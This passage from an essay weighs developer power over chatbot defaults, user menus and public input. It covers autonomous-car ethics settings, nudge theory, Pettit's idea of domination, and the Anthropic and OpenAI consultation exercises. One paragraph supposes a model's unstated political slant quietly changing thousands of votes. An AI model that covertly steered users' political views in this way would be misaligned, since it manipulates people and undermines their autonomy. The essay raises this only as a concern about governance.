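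The designer also makes moral decisions that the knob doesn't control. In another example from Contissa and colleagues, staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. The passenger is safe either way, so the setting makes no difference. A car that minimises expected deaths stays on course, which gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8, while a car that minimises the highest risk to any one person swerves, which lowers that risk from 90% to 60%. Contissa and colleagues prefer the first rule, and a passenger who prefers the second can't choose it.

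They also report an argument that one compulsory setting would serve everyone better, because personal settings would lead to results that society doesn't want. But in surveys from 2015, most people approved of cars that minimised deaths but wanted to ride in one that protected its passengers, and most disliked the idea of a law requiring the first kind. The researchers, whose paper is reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, warned that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

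Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, takes a middle position, based on research into choice architecture. He would have the authorities mandate default settings, which would govern the cars of everyone who never opened the menu, and let users who objected change them within limits. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, defend user settings partly because they leave a human who can answer for what the machine does. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against having any, both on utilitarian grounds and on the ground that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

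The comparison with chatbots fails because the car debate is mainly about who gets hurt. A selfish crash setting endangers pedestrians who had no say in it, whereas a ChatGPT user who sets Warm to Less mostly affects only themselves, so the main reason for limiting the setting doesn't apply. ChatGPT users can also read a reply and change the setting a moment later, while a car owner may not see an ethics setting take effect until a fatal crash.

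The comparison works better for settings that affect other people, such as how readily a model writes political messages aimed at particular groups, or how far an AI agent may mislead the other side when it negotiates for its user. Lin's point about liability applies to these settings, because a company that offers them shares responsibility for how its customers use them.

### Someone has to choose a default

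Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in their 2008 book *Nudge* that influencing people's choices is often unavoidable. Their example is a manager of school cafeterias who learns that the order of the dishes affects which foods children take. The dishes have to go in some order, so she will influence the children whatever she does. A chatbot has to reply with some degree of warmth and at some length, so by the same reasoning its developer does nothing wrong merely by having a default.

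This is a good answer to anyone who objects to defaults as such, but it doesn't justify any particular default. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, the manager's options include the order that is best for the children, the order that makes the most money, and the order that favours the suppliers who offer the biggest bribes. The manager has to choose some order, but nobody would accept that as an excuse for taking bribes. A chatbot user can likewise reasonably ask whether a company set the default warmth to help people or to keep them talking.

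Developers can also avoid more of these choices than this defence suggests. They can ask new users to choose, as one employer did with its pension plan, although nobody would answer questions about hundreds of attributes. Changing a default is easier to avoid than setting the first one. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's style five times in five months, it could in principle have kept the old style for current users or asked them whether they wanted the new one. The company has no choice only when a new model can't reproduce the old style, and even then it decides when to retire the old model.

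### How much less power a menu gives

A developer could admit that its defaults need defending but argue that designing a menu gives it much less power than deciding the outcome. That is true in principle, but how much less power it has depends on how many people use the menu.

Suppose users' preferences for how blunt an assistant should be are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The developer can fix bluntness at 5, or make 5 the default and let users pick any level within a range. The table shows how far the setting is from what people want, on average:

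| Design | Average distance from what users want |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 2.5 |
| Range of 3 to 7; everyone picks the closest level | 0.9 |
| Range of 3 to 7; one user in five picks, and the rest stay at 5 | 2.2 |
| Range of 0 to 10; one user in five picks, and the rest stay at 5 | 2.0 |

Even a fairly narrow range brings most of the benefit if everyone chooses a setting, but the whole range hardly helps if only one user in five does. These figures hold only if people who leave the setting alone want the same variety of things as everyone else. If many of them stay at 5 because they like it, the table overstates the average distance in the last two rows and the developer's power.

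Scale also matters, because a user controls one assistant while a developer influences all of them. Suppose a model's unstated slant on a referendum changes the vote of one in every 500 people who ask about it. If five million people ask, 10,000 votes change, even though each person still has nearly complete control over their own vote. No user has comparable power over the developer or other users.

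Such effects add up only when people's choices contribute to a shared result, as votes do. A million people's emoji preferences don't produce one. The reply about degree is therefore strong for matters of private taste that people bother to adjust. It is much weaker for political slant, which is hard for users to see and which no major menu lets them set.

### Power that people can see and contest

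Even a small power can be objectionable if the people subject to it can do nothing about it. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, that is, without having to take that person's interests into account. A kind master still dominates his slave, because he could stop being kind whenever he liked. But people can live under considerable power without being dominated if they can see what it does and contest it effectively. A developer might claim that its power over menus and defaults meets these conditions.

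The claim is fairly strong on visibility, because OpenAI describes the arrangement openly. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while users direct the model's work within those boundaries. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules also restrains the company, since it has to make any change to them explicit. If a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, outsiders would have no specific boundary to argue about.

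Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic says it can disclose those principles in plain language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, agrees that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the "opaque choices" of hired raters. Readers still can't tell from either company's document how warm a model will be by default.

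Contestability is the weaker half. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises never to use hidden messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The promise is valuable, and anyone who caught the company breaking it could embarrass it badly. But OpenAI made the promise voluntarily and could withdraw it by editing the document, so users depend on the company's goodwill, somewhat as people with a kind master do. Complaints can work, as they did for the customers who got GPT-4o back for six months, but those customers' only means of making OpenAI listen was to cancel their subscriptions.

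Cancelling gives people some protection, because a developer can do less to them against their will when they can easily switch to another assistant. Pettit's theory is also about choices that matter in a person's life, so being unable to adjust the number of headings isn't domination. The worry grows as people rely more on one assistant for advice about their health, money or politics. The test in his account is whether the people affected by a default or a bound can force whoever set it to reconsider.

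### Asking the public

Public input might give people that ability. Anthropic tried it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the partners asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own through Polis, an online platform that governments and researchers use to find out what large groups think.

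*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four researchers, two from each organisation, then turned the results into principles for training. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was equally good at its tasks. But involving the public did not satisfy everybody, because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, the chosen principles apply even when the user rejects some or all of them.

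OpenAI took longer to act on its own proposal. It funded outside experiments with democratic input and then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build on them. Before releasing the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. These studies influenced some of the text, though OpenAI said they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

That August, OpenAI published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons for the rankings.

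OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the replies two at a time, as is common for rankings, guessing would score 50%. The figure also measures agreement with how one model applied the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what it had learned about people's preferences.

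OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to what participants wanted. In one approach, a language model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes and tested which ones raised agreement. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a language model checked them against participants' stated reasons. The researcher picked up subtleties that the automated approach missed, such as how people wanted the model to handle hints of suicidal intent. OpenAI reviewed every proposal internally before it could change the document.

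OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes the outcomes. One change that OpenAI adopted made clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. This clarified an existing rule without reversing it. OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial proposals:

- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.
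- A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said that this matched its existing intentions but needed more work on safeguards, and put it off.

Less than two months later, OpenAI said that it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. Altman answered the resulting criticism by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This is a fair argument for letting adults decide for themselves. But OpenAI still chose the timing, having postponed the change in August even though a large share of participants supported it.

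### Who wrote the questions and who could refuse the answers

Bachrach and Baratz argued that power in city politics includes keeping issues off the agenda, and this applies to consultations too. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the data from OpenAI's exercise in *CoVal* and described how the company had prepared the material. The prompts came from principles in the Model Spec that reasonable people might dispute, such as being empathetic or avoiding erotica. Language models wrote the replies that participants ranked. Participants therefore commented on subjects that OpenAI had already written rules about.

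| Step | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The organisers asked for chatbot rules in general | OpenAI built prompts from its existing principles |
| Adding something new | Participants could add rules | Participants could add criteria for a good reply, but only their author rated them |
| Turning answers into rules | Four researchers from the two organisations | A researcher or a language model |
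| Approving the result | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's handling of participants' own criteria shows, on a small scale, how a procedure can favour whoever designs it. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria supplied by OpenAI on a scale from −10 to 10, and could then write their own. In a later scoring system based on this data, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A supplied criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that a single participant wrote. This weighting has a sensible reason, since one person's rating is weak evidence of what a crowd wants. But nobody asked the other 15 participants to rate the new criterion, so it had no chance to gain support.

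The same research gives a reason to keep user control even if public input improves, since a default that fits the public as a whole can still be wrong for many of the people in it. Hitzig and colleagues tested how well scores based on the public's criteria predicted which of two new replies people would prefer. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases.

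In both exercises the company could also reject the answers. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the provider kept final authority over the people it surveyed. OpenAI had good reason to keep it in this case. Participants judged each reply in isolation, without having to consider what tailored political messages might do to an election or whether erotica might reach children. OpenAI says it needs more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. It also acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and that a process with so many automated parts may lack legitimacy.

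One objection is that no arrangement could meet the demand for shared control if each step only moves the decision to whoever designed the step above it. Users choose from a menu, a company designs the menu, the public advises the company, and somebody has to design the public consultation.

Democracies face the same difficulty, because somebody had to write the rules for the first election without an election. People generally accept this because they can later change those rules through the representatives they elect. The regress stops being a serious problem once the people affected can reopen the earlier decisions, including who gets to ask the questions, even if it doesn't end in a choice that everyone made together.

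Neither exercise met that standard. Participants couldn't put a subject on OpenAI's agenda, reject its interpretation of their views or appeal against its refusals. The exercises were useful as consultations, because a company that knows where the public disagrees with it has less excuse for ignoring the disagreement. Modest changes would bring them closer to shared control. OpenAI could let participants choose some of the subjects, show them the drafted rules before adopting them, and commit in advance to accepting the results on questions where it sees no serious risk to others.

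### Defaults that the law sets

Legislators already regulate defaults in other fields, and voters can remove them. They have done it in several ways:

| Law | What it does to defaults |
|---|---|
| SECURE 2.0 Act (United States, 2022) | Makes most new 401(k) plans enrol employees automatically at 3% to 10% of pay, with the right to opt out |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data that each purpose needs |
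| Consumer Rights Directive (EU) | Lets customers reclaim extra charges that a seller added through a preset option, such as a pre-ticked box |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Makes designated platforms ask users to choose among services such as search engines and browsers |

Like Formosa's proposal for cars, the pension law mandates a default that people may opt out of. It works because legislators can state a contribution rate as a percentage of pay, but warmth has no such unit. A law that fixed a chatbot's default warmth would have to specify how to score it, and somebody would then have to write the guidelines, train the annotators and build the scoring model. The developer's power over definitions would pass to a regulator or, more probably, return to the developer through the technical standards that implement the law.

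Political slant is a more serious problem, because a government that set an assistant's default political stance could use it to favour itself. Citizens can stop using one company's model, but they could not so easily escape a rule that bound every company. In Kirk and colleagues' three tiers, the law has the narrower role of imposing restrictions that no company or user may lift. This narrower role is better here, because laws against specific harms are easier to write and to challenge in court than laws about how an assistant should sound.

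Legislators could also regulate how developers change defaults without choosing the defaults. They could require a company to tell users when a default changes, to preserve the effect of any setting a user has deliberately chosen, and to publish how many people change each setting. OpenAI's accidental cut to the Extended thinking time in early 2026 would have broken the second rule. The third would let outsiders see whether a menu gives users real influence or is hardly used. The Digital Markets Act offers another model because it covers virtual assistants in principle, but it concerns which assistant a device uses, not how that assistant behaves.

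Rules like these would give some users a way to force a company to reconsider, which the surveys did not. But the rules would apply only in the places that passed them. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries and ChatGPT's default reaches people in many more, so most users would get these protections only if the company chose to extend them.
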